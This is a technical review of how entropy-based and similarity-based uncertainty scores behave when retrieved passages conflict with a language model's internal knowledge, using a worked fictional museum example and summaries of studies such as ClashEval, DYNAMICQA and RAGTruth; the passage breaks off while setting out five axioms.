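# When uncertainty scores disagree about answers built on retrieved passages

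## Retrieved passages, internal knowledge and the two kinds of score

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After training, the model can answer many questions using only the knowledge stored in its parameters, or weights. Research papers call this parametric knowledge, and a plainer name is internal knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component also fetches passages from a document collection and the system adds them to the prompt, so the model generates its answer from both the question and the passages. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes RAG as the dominant way to tie a model's answers to current facts.

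Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems can still make errors. A retrieved passage can be wrong, out of date or irrelevant, and a model can generate an answer that a good passage does not support. Developers want to detect bad answers before users read them, and many of the candidate scores fall into two families. Entropy-type scores measure the uncertainty expressed in the model's own probabilities. Similarity-type scores measure how close an answer is to some other text, often the retrieved passage. The two can disagree when a system adds a passage to the prompt. The entropy of the answers can rise, which suggests more risk, while their similarity to the passage also rises, which suggests less.

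Suppose a model is asked what year the fictional Marlow Street Museum opened, and it usually answers 1902 when there is no passage in its prompt. The search component then fetches a page from a town guide that gives the year as 1910. Researchers call this disagreement between the passage and the model's internal knowledge a knowledge conflict. A page giving 1902 would have agreed with the internal knowledge, and a page about repairs to the museum's roof would have supported neither answer.

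*Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports that such conflicts often arise because the documents contain newer information than the training data. Two passages in the same prompt can also contradict each other. The model's internal knowledge can be inconsistent too, so that the model gives different answers to different wordings of one question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of conflict. The museum question involves only a conflict between a passage and internal knowledge.

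### Faithful answers and factual answers

An answer is faithful if the passage supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the distinction to single claims and point out that either property can occur without the other. Suppose that the museum really did open in 1902:

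| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The passage gives 1902 and the answer is 1902 | The passage gives 1910 and the answer is 1910 |
| **Not faithful** | The passage gives 1910 and the answer is 1902 | The passage gives 1910 and the answer is 1921 |

A model that copies the town guide's mistake and answers 1910 is faithful to the passage but wrong, while a model that answers 1902 despite the guide is unfaithful but right. If the guide were correct and the museum had opened in 1910, the two answers would swap columns, because 1910 would be true and 1902 false. They would stay in the same rows, because their relation to the passage would not change. Faithfulness is therefore easier to check than factuality, since it requires only the passage and the answer, whereas factuality requires outside evidence. Researchers disagree about which of these cells count as "hallucination".

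### Scores from the model's own probabilities

Write $x$ for everything in the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In RAG the prompt $x$ contains the passage as well as the question, so a new passage changes every one of these probabilities.

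**Token entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position. In the notation of Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, with $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and the score for an answer is the average of $H_t$ over its positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that one token has all the probability.

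**Perplexity** uses only the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in the answer:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A low perplexity means the model gave the answer's tokens high probability. Suppose the year is a single token, and the model gives 1902 a probability of 0.8 and 1910 a probability of 0.2. The token entropy at that position is 0.50 nats whichever year the model outputs, but the perplexity is 1.25 if the whole answer is "1902" and 5 if it is "1910".

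Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, make a general form of this distinction. They use "uncertainty" for a property of the prompt, the dispersion of its possible answers, and "confidence" for a property of one particular answer to that prompt. By these definitions, perplexity is a measure of confidence, except that higher perplexity means lower confidence. A researcher can also compute the perplexity of an answer that a person or a different model wrote, though the result still depends on the prompt and the scoring model. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, stress that uncertainty is a property of an answer under a given context, not of the answer alone.

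Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so near-certain tokens dilute doubt about an important one. In the museum question, if the year comes at the end of a five-token sentence whose other four tokens are nearly certain, the two perplexities fall to about 1.05 and 1.38, although the doubt about the year is the same. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection across several models, warns that perplexity is sensitive to wording, answer length and how a model splits text into tokens.

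**Predictive entropy** moves from single tokens to whole answers:

$$\mathrm{PE}(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x).$$

The sum runs over every answer the model could generate, which is too many to list, so researchers sample $B$ answers and average $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over them. Long answers look more uncertain than short ones because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. A common remedy is to divide each log-probability by the answer's length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

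Length is not the only trouble. Predictive entropy treats "1902" and "It opened in 1902" as two different outcomes, so a model can have high predictive entropy merely because it has several ways to word one answer. **Semantic entropy**, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, removes this effect. The method samples several answers, sorts them into groups that share a meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group $c$, and takes the entropy over groups:

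$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x).$$

Kuhn and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

Many commercial systems hide their probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues offer a "discrete" version that replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples falling in each group. Suppose that someone puts the museum question to the model ten times, and eight answers give 1902 while two give 1910. However the answers word it, there are two groups, with shares 0.8 and 0.2, and

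$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.179 + 0.322 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

An even split would give $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, ten different years $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and ten identical years zero.

The estimator differs between papers. Kuhn and colleagues average $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, as does *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025). For shares of 0.8 and 0.2, this formula gives 0.92. Values from papers that use different estimators are therefore not on the same scale.

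Token entropy and perplexity measure uncertainty within a single answer, while semantic entropy measures disagreement among several. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. None of these scores detects an error that the model repeats confidently. If the model outputs 1902 with near certainty every time and the museum opened in 1910, all of them come out low. Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy targets only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that another random seed would have produced a different one.

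### Three meanings of similarity

Papers on hallucination detection use "similarity" for three different comparisons, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Sample agreement compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. Hoche and colleagues split the calculation into a rule for comparing two answers and a rule for summarising all the comparisons in one number. Lin and colleagues try a crude comparison, word overlap, which is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. They also try a classifier that predicts whether one answer implies the other. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) describes the simplest summary, which counts the groups of answers that differ in meaning. The count is two for the museum samples, but it would also be two for an even split, so it loses information about how many answers fall in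 each group.

Lin and colleagues propose finer summaries. One, called the sum of eigenvalues, treats the answers as points in a network whose links are weighted by similarity, and uses the network's structure to compute a graded version of the number of meanings. Another, the degree-matrix score, equals the average dissimilarity over all ordered pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. We can set the similarity of two museum answers to 1 if they give the same year and 0 otherwise. Of the hundred pairs, 64 match on 1902 and 4 match on 1910, so the remaining 32 give a score of 0.32.

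Passage similarity compares an answer with the retrieved passage. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder model assigns to a text so that texts with related content get nearby lists. Ansari and Agrahari compute

$$\mathrm{Drift}(a, C) = \lVert E(a) - E(C) \rVert_2,$$

the straight-line distance between the embedding of the answer $a$ and that of the passage $C$. They call it semantic drift, and a larger value means an answer further from the passage. Fadeeva and colleagues prefer AlignScore, a model whose developers trained it to rate whether a piece of evidence is factually consistent with a claim. It comes nearer to faithfulness as defined above than a distance between embeddings, which takes in the topic and wording of both texts along with the year.

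The remaining comparison is between an answer and a reference answer, which a dataset's makers recorded as correct. Experiments use it to decide which answers count as right. It cannot serve as a warning in a working system, because no reference answer is available there.

Sample agreement measures spread, as entropy does, even though it may be called similarity. The table below shows this for ten samples when the passage gives 1910. The last column is an ideal passage similarity that depends only on the year. All the figures are calculated, not measured from a model.

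| Samples giving 1902 / 1910 | Semantic entropy (nats) | Degree-matrix score | Share matching the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 / 8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Semantic entropy and the degree-matrix score usually rise and fall together when the rule for comparing answers is sound. They can diverge when the rule is poor. For example, by word overlap, "The museum opened in 1902" is much closer to "The museum opened in 1910" than to "It was 1902", even though the first and last give the same year.

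The share of answers that match the passage does not track entropy. Suppose the model first gives 1902 in all ten answers, and the town guide shifts five of them to 1910. Entropy rises from zero to 0.69, which indicates more risk, while the share matching the passage rises from 0 to 0.5, which indicates less. If the guide shifts the other five too, entropy falls back to zero and the share rises to 1, so both scores indicate less risk than after the first shift. Entropy is also the same whether eight answers give 1902 or eight give 1910, because it does not depend on which answer is more common. The sharp disagreement is therefore between spread and closeness to the passage, and whether it appears depends on the model's initial answers and how many of them a contradicting passage changes.

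### How researchers grade the scores

Researchers test a score by comparing it with labels that mark some answers as good and others as bad. They usually summarize the comparison with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad answers have entropies of 0.69 and 0.33, and two good ones have entropies of 0.50 and 0. Three of the four pairings of a bad answer with a good one are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank good answers as riskier. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer cannot use it to choose the value at which to raise the alarm.

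An AUROC also depends on which answers are labeled bad. If the passage wrongly gives 1910 and the model answers 1902, which is correct, the answer is bad under faithfulness labels but good under factuality labels. The same score can therefore have a high AUROC with one set of labels and a low AUROC with the other.

The labels come from several sources. For short answers, Soudani and colleagues use exact match, which accepts an answer only if every token matches the reference. Where wording varies, many researchers use a second language model as a judge. They give it the question, the answer and either the reference or the passage, and prompt it for a verdict. Hoche and colleagues have a judge compare answers with references. In the part of their study that reduces retrieval, Ansari and Agrahari have a judge decide whether the passage supports the answer, and they check its verdicts against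 a second judge's. Judges also make mistakes, and Fadeeva and colleagues manually rechecked every claim their judge had labelled false or unverifiable because those labels were much less reliable than its "true" labels.

An entailment model, or NLI (natural language inference) model, is a classifier that decides whether one text supports a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. It is usually far smaller than the language model under test. Semantic entropy uses it to group answers, putting two in the same group if each entails the other. The input has to include the question as well, because "1902" on its own isn't a claim. The same classifier can also check whether an answer is faithful to a passage. For example, the town guide contradicts "1902", and the page about roof repairs leaves it open.

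Human labels are scarcer, and a common source of them for RAG is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains nearly 18,000 answers from six models on three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing businesses from structured data, and summarising news. Annotators marked each stretch of text that departed from the source and classified it as a conflict or a "baseless" addition, and as evident or subtle. In one example, the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures was 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy in the passages but 20 to 32 in the answer, which is an evident conflict.

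Two annotators labeled every answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained any hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the exact spans. Answers on which they differed considerably got a third review. Studies of uncertainty scores often need one label per answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the question-answering part and its official test set of 875 answers, and counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span.

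RAGTruth has two limits. First, its answers come from 2023 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer systems have since overtaken. Second, its main labels record faithfulness to the source. Niu and colleagues labelled details missing from the source as hallucinations even where they might be true, though they added a tag so that others could treat such cases differently. If the town guide had left out the opening year, an annotator following these rules would mark a correct "1902" as a hallucination.

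## When the passage contradicts what the model has learned

Take the museum question again, and let $p$ be the share of sampled answers that give the passage's year, 1910. Suppose that all the other answers give 1902, the year from the model's internal knowledge. With only two answers in play, semantic entropy depends on $p$ alone:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An ideal passage similarity is just $p$, so it rises whenever the passage wins over more of the answers. The slope of the entropy is

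$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is positive while $p$ is below one half and negative above it. If the town guide moves $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5, agreement with the passage rises and so does entropy, from 0.50 to 0.69 nats. A guide persuasive enough to move $p$ to 0.9 would bring entropy down to 0.33, which is lower than it was with no passage at all.

Suppose that without the passage the model gives its original answer $m$ times as often as the passage's answer, with $m$ above 1, and that the passage multiplies the odds of its own answer by $k$. The odds of 1910 against 1902 then go from $1/m$ to $k/m$. Entropy is the same for odds of $1/m$ and $m$, so it returns to its starting value when $k = m^2$. It ends up higher than before if $k$ is between 1 and $m^2$, and lower if $k$ is above $m^2$. In the museum example $m$ is 4, so the guide has to multiply the odds by more than 16 to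 reduce entropy. Moving $p$ to 0.5 takes a factor of 4, and moving it to 0.9 takes a factor of 36.

The table below holds the passage's strength fixed at $k = 9$ and varies the model's initial answers.

| Share giving 1910 without the passage | Share giving 1910 with it | Entropy without (nats) | Entropy with (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
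| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Agreement with the passage increases in every row, while entropy increases, stays the same or decreases depending on the row. With real passages, $k$ can vary between questions, and a confusing passage can also make a model produce a third year, which raises entropy without increasing agreement.

A change in entropy is therefore a poor test for contradiction. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) uses this test by comparing the entropy of the model's unaided answer with the entropy of its answer when the prompt includes facts from a knowledge graph. It treats a rise as a possible conflict with the model's internal knowledge and a fall as agreement. But in the last row of the table, entropy falls even though the passage contradicts the model's more common answer.

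Contradictions between two documents produce the same ambiguity. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models biomedical questions with one document, then added a second that took the opposite position. When the first document was incorrect and the correct one was added before it, four models became more certain, even though the documents contradicted each other. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one reduced certainty, especially when the incorrect one came first. The paper suggests that uncertainty often reflects which document dominates the answer rather than the contradiction itself.

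### An account based on conditional entropy

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs*, derive a curve of similar shape in a different way. They start from the conditional entropy $H(O \mid R, Q)$, the uncertainty about the output $O$ given the retrieved text $R$ and the query $Q$. Uncertainty depends on the difference $I_c - I_s$. Conflicting information, $I_c$, is large when the retrieved text is improbable given what the model has learned about the same point, and supplementary information, $I_s$, is large when the text is new to the model. When the difference is well below a certain boundary, the model relies on the passage, and when it is well above, the model relies on internal knowledge. Near the boundary, neither source clearly dominates and uncertainty peaks. In the two-answer formula, these three regions correspond to $p$ near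 1, near 0 and near one half, respectively.

The derivation is less rigorous than the picture suggests. One step makes an answer's probability proportional to $I_c - I_s$, even though that difference can be negative. The curve that Wang and colleagues draw is $-p \log p$, which is only one answer's contribution to the entropy. It peaks at about $p = 0.37$, and adding the other answer's contribution moves the peak to an even split. They also concede that nobody can measure $I_c - I_s$ directly in a real model.

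Wang and colleagues asked Llama2-7B and Qwen-7B to choose between an option from internal knowledge and an option from the external text. Uncertainty fell when the share of contradicting text rose from half to all of the external information, and it also fell in a parallel test with supplementary text. But they calculated this uncertainty from the proportions of questions in the whole dataset that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A model that got half the questions right and the other half wrong would score 1 bit, even if the entropy of each answer was zero. The result is compatible with their account, but it does not show what happens to the entropy of an individual answer.

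### How often models adopt an altered fact

The formula does not determine how large $p$ is in practice. A common way to find out is to change a fact in a genuine document and see which version the model repeats. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this for 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight, significant or comical variants, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

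The study tested six leading models of the time. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 60.8% of cases, its own in 32.7% and something else in the rest. Claude Opus gave the document's answer in only 31.3% of these cases. Llama-3 gave neither answer in 26.3% of them, so a formula that allows for only two answers can miss many responses. When only the document was right, GPT-4o adopted its answer 90.3% of the time. These figures are shares of questions and do not show how repeated answers to one question would divide, so they cannot stand in for $p$.

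For the models that disclose token probabilities, Wu and colleagues also compared the probability of the original answer with the rate at which the model switched to the document's version. The switching rate fell as the probability rose, with fitted slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. Models also adopted extreme alterations less often than mild ones. Both results fit the odds picture, since a more probable original answer means a larger $m$ and an implausible alteration means a smaller $k$. The slopes are shallow, though, so switching fell by only 10 to 45 points as the original answer's probability went from near 0 to near 1.

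Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the two answers, keeping the original if its average token probability was higher than that of the answer given with the document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because probabilities with and without a document had very different distributions, Wu and colleagues next compared percentiles instead of raw values, and accuracy reached 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, while errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (The 30.4% is half of the 60.8% above because its denominator includes both kinds of case.) Reverting to the original answer at random, often enough to produce the same 8.5%, gave an accuracy of 57.5%. Confidence therefore carries some information about which source to use, at least after this adjustment and on a dataset with far more errors than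 ordinary retrieval would introduce.

### Do larger models override the passage more often?

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) measures how often models override a retrieved passage that contradicts what they have learned. It tests Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Each question was asked four ways: alone, with a passage containing the answer, with that passage surrounded by irrelevant text, and with a version of the passage in which software had replaced the answer with an invented one. The reported rate of overriding the altered passage was 34.9% for the 1.5B model, 33.1% for the 7B, 42.5% for the 72B and 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

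These rates count a case as an override if the probability of the original answer, averaged over its tokens, is above 5%, even if the model gives a different answer. If a model gave 1902 a probability of 0.06 and 1910 a probability of 0.94, then 94 of every 100 samples would follow the town guide, but the case would still count as an override under Or's rule. Names with several tokens can pass the threshold at even lower probabilities, because the average is a geometric mean. Suppose the first token of a three-token name has a probability of 0.001 and the other two have 0.99 each, since the rest of a name is easy to predict once it has begun. The whole name has a probability just under one in a thousand, but the average is about 0.10. The 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini therefore shows that the original answer often kept some probability, not that the model gave that answer in nearly half of the conflicts.

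The matching claim that the two small models followed the altered passage in 65–67% of cases has the same defect. That figure is 100% minus the override rate, so it includes any case in which the model gave a third answer.

The models also had different baselines. With no passage, the original answer passed the 5% threshold in 55.9% of cases for the 72B model and 62.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Dividing each override rate by its own baseline gives 76% for both, compared with 65% and 64% for the two smaller models. This correction is rough, because different questions may pass the threshold in the two conditions, but it leaves little sign of a difference between GPT-4o-mini and the 72B model. Some effect of size may remain, though Or raises another possible explanation for it, which is that large models may be better at recognizing an invented name as out of place.

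Or's main measure, Normalized Context Utilization (NCU), concerns how much a passage raises the probability of a target answer. It starts from the logarithm of that answer's perplexity, also called its log-loss. Call this $S$, with $S_{\text{prior}}$ for its value when the prompt contains only the question and $S_{\text{post}}$ for its value with the passage added. Then

$$\mathrm{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{prior}} - S_{\text{post}}}{S_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon},$$

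where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. The main version cuts the result off at 0 and 1. On this version the three Qwen models scored between 0.864 and 0.868 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.777.

Without the cut-off, the averages were 0.620, −74, −21 and −7,779, in the order of the override rates above. These figures depend largely on the denominator. If a passage raises $S$ by 1 nat, the score is about −1.4 when the target's initial probability was 0.5. When it was 0.9999, the same increase gives a score of about −9,100, and a handful of such cases can determine the average for thousands of questions. The extreme value for GPT-4o-mini is a mathematical artifact, as Or acknowledges. A more reliable comparison is the share of cases in which confidence in the target fell at all, which was 9.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 3.8% for the 1.5B model. A fall is not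 necessarily a fault, because a model that follows a passage contradicting its original answer has to give that answer less probability.

The study calls $S$ entropy, but the log-loss on one chosen answer does not measure how widely the model's answers spread. In the museum example the two come apart:

| Share giving 1910 | Entropy (nats) | Log-loss on 1902 | Log-loss on 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
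| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The log-loss on 1902 keeps rising as the model adopts the passage. The model's answers become more consistent in the move from 0.5 to 0.9, but anyone who read the log-loss column as entropy would conclude that the model had become less certain.

### Whether initial entropy predicts a change of answer

If a passage can shift a weakly held answer more easily, high entropy before retrieval might identify the questions on which a passage will have the most influence. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DYNAMICQA* with facts of different stability. Their dataset has 2,500 questions about static facts, which nobody had revised on the public database Wikidata; 2,495 about temporal facts, which had changed over time; and 694 about disputable facts, taken from reversed edits to controversial Wikipedia articles. Each question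 comes with two short contexts that give different answers. For static and temporal facts, one context is the original Wikipedia text and the other replaces the answer with a similar but false name.

Marjanović and colleagues had three models of about 7 billion parameters answer each question ten times with and without a context. They measured semantic entropy and a "coherent persuasion score". For the score, they grouped answers by meaning, averaged the token probabilities within each group, and took the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups from the two conditions. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A high score means that the context changed the model's output a lot, in whatever direction.

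The models switched to the context's answer most often for static facts. Llama-2 did so in 78.4% of static cases, compared with 61.0% of temporal and 63.8% of disputable ones, and the other two models showed the same order. This surprised the researchers, because static facts vary little in the training data and are presumably unlikely to change.

Initial entropy did not predict the size of the shift. On the temporal questions, its correlation with Llama-2's persuasion score was 0.003. The number of times editors had revised a fact was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, and the subject's popularity had a weak correlation of 0.10. A regression on all the predictors explained only about 14% of the variation.

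One reason may be that high entropy has several causes. A model can have two strong competing answers, or it can guess widely because it has learned almost nothing about the subject, and a passage may not affect both states in the same way. Wide guessing was probably common here, because the three models answered only 7–13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without a context. *ClashEval* did find a link with initial confidence, but it used stronger models and measured the probability of one particular answer.

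Adding a context lowered average semantic entropy in six of the nine combinations of model and fact type, in line with the average effect of adding passages in other studies. Entropy rose slightly on static facts for Mistral (from 11.49 to 11.76) and Qwen2 (from 10.43 to 10.59). Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the context introduced a competing answer where the model previously had none. Entropy rose more for Qwen2 on disputable facts, from 10.40 to 10.96, which they do not discuss. These values are far higher than those in the museum example because the estimator uses the probabilities of complete answers and weights all groups equally. The averages seem to pool the original and altered contexts, so they do not isolate the effect of contradiction.

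### What makes a model keep its original answer

Studies have found very different rates at which models adopt altered facts from a passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites one early experiment in which models kept their original answers about 47% of the time and another in which they adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. It proposes that the rates differ because researchers have been comparing three different situations. When the prompt contains only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most. When the model's own earlier answer is also in the conversation, the outcome depends more on how well the model has learned the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, they outweigh everything else.

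Jeripity Venkata tested this on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, giving five models a one-sentence false statement as the document. Wikipedia page views served as a proxy for how often each fact appeared in training. The table shows how often the models adopted the false statement. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone, well-known facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Instruction to use own knowledge |
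|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false statement essentially every time. (The paper's discussion section gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts after it has committed to an answer, but the results section reports that figure for obscure facts.) DeepSeek's rates were lower after it had given its own answer, partly because about a quarter of those replies endorsed neither version.

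Of these results, the effect of instructions is the most problematic for uncertainty scores, because rewording the instructions can move a model from one low-entropy end of the curve to the other even when the question and document stay the same. Jeripity Venkata collected one answer per condition at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, so the experiment provides no entropies to check this.

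*Memory vs. Context?* found similar sensitivity in 31 open models. Changing only the form of the question, for example by opening it with "Of course", changed how often models kept their original answers by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models kept their original answers more often (rank correlation 0.53 across all models and types of fact), partly because some small models had never learned the facts and so had no original answer to keep. Training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of original answers by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to adopt the false claim.

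The effect of how common a fact is in training data is less settled. In *Memory vs. Context?*, 17 of the 31 models kept their answers more often for frequently mentioned countries, as expected, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not. Jeripity Venkata found a clear effect of popularity and none of revision counts, whereas revision counts mattered more than popularity in *DYNAMICQA*. The two datasets cover different kinds of facts, since a film's director does not change the way an officeholder does. The revision counts also differ, because Jeripity Venkata counted edits to a subject's whole entry rather than to the particular fact.

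Two further studies connect resistance to measures of the model's state. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) scores how well a model can answer a question unaided, on a scale from 0 to 1, and proposes one rule for three models from the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. Under this rule, the model keeps its original answer if the score is above 0.7 and otherwise examines the passage. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi (2026) varied the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence for 12 health claims. Four models differed widely in how readily they changed position, though almost nothing moved any of them towards clearly false claims. The differences were associated with one indicator of internal uncertainty in Qwen and another in Llama, which is weak support for any general rule.

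Most of this evidence comes from artificial conflicts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, compares datasets of such conflicts with documents retrieved for real claims and reports that the artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given. With real retrieval, more cases may therefore fall towards the end of the curve where the model follows the passage and entropy is low.

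### Confident answers from misleading passages

A false passage can make an answer worse and the model more certain of it. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, looked for this effect in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. With misleading passages, the share of correct answers to each question was mostly near zero.

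Zhou and colleagues then selected the questions that went from mostly correct (over 60% of samples) to mostly wrong (under 40%) when the misleading passage was added. The models' uncertainty should have risen on these questions if it reflected the conflict, but its distribution narrowed and shifted towards lower values, most strongly in Gemma3-12B and only modestly in Fanar1-9B. Because the selection included only questions on which the passage had made most answers wrong, it left out those on which the passage divided the answers evenly, where entropy would be highest.

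Their measure is also different from entropy. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and treats large logits as strong evidence:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)},$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the $K$ largest logits at a token position. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this value but leaves all the probabilities, and hence the entropy, unchanged. A fall in EU does not guarantee a fall in entropy.

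In one example from the paper, however, the probabilities became more concentrated. Asked who the president of the United States was, Qwen2.5-7B gave its top token, "Joe", a logit of 30.6, with the next candidate at 25.9. When the model was given a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, its top token was the beginning of "Oliver", at 45.3 against 32.0 for the next. This wider gap put nearly all the probability on the false name. Zhou and colleagues call such errors confabulations, but they are not arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Another random seed would probably produce the same wrong name, so semantic entropy would stay low.

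*LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy on passages that ordinary retrieval had returned. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 5,008 questions ten times, using a different retrieved passage each time. A passage counted as misleading only if two judge models agreed that it was. The average entropy of the first answer token was 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for the rest. The gap is small, and the rest include useless passages, which may leave a model uncertain for lack of information. These averages alone do not prove that misleading passages produce more certainty than helpful ones.

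A natural rule for choosing an answer is to keep whichever of the ten has the lowest entropy. This rule chose a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than the 28.9% expected from a random choice. It still improved the answers overall compared with using the search system's top passage, raising the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, from 0.477 to 0.515. Hsu and colleagues reduced the rate of choosing misleading passages from 30.3% to 26.0% by inserting a fixed sentence between the passage and the question. They had optimized this sentence to raise entropy on misleading passages and leave entropy low on supporting ones.

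Comparing the model's output with and without the passage can reveal a conflict, but not which source to trust. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that the divergence between the two outputs rises when the passage is wrong, but is the same whether or not the model's own answer is right. AdaCAD uses this divergence to decide how strongly to push the output towards the passage, so it pushes hardest when the passage is wrong. On questions the model could answer correctly unaided, wrong passages led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

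## Testing whether uncertainty scores respond to what a passage says

A useful uncertainty score should fall when a passage confirms the model's answer and rise when the passage contradicts it. Soudani and colleagues formalized this expectation as five axioms and tested seven scores, none of which satisfied all five. The most serious failure was that adding a passage often lowered the scores for wrong answers too.

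### The five axioms

Let $r_1$ be the model's answer to the question alone and $r_2$ its answer when the prompt also contains a passage $c$. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the uncertainty scores of the two answers. The axioms use four relations:

- $r_1 \equiv r_2$: the two answers have the same meaning.
- $c \models r$: a reader could infer from the passage that $r$ is the correct answer.
- $c \perp r$: a reader could infer from the passage that $r$ is incorrect.
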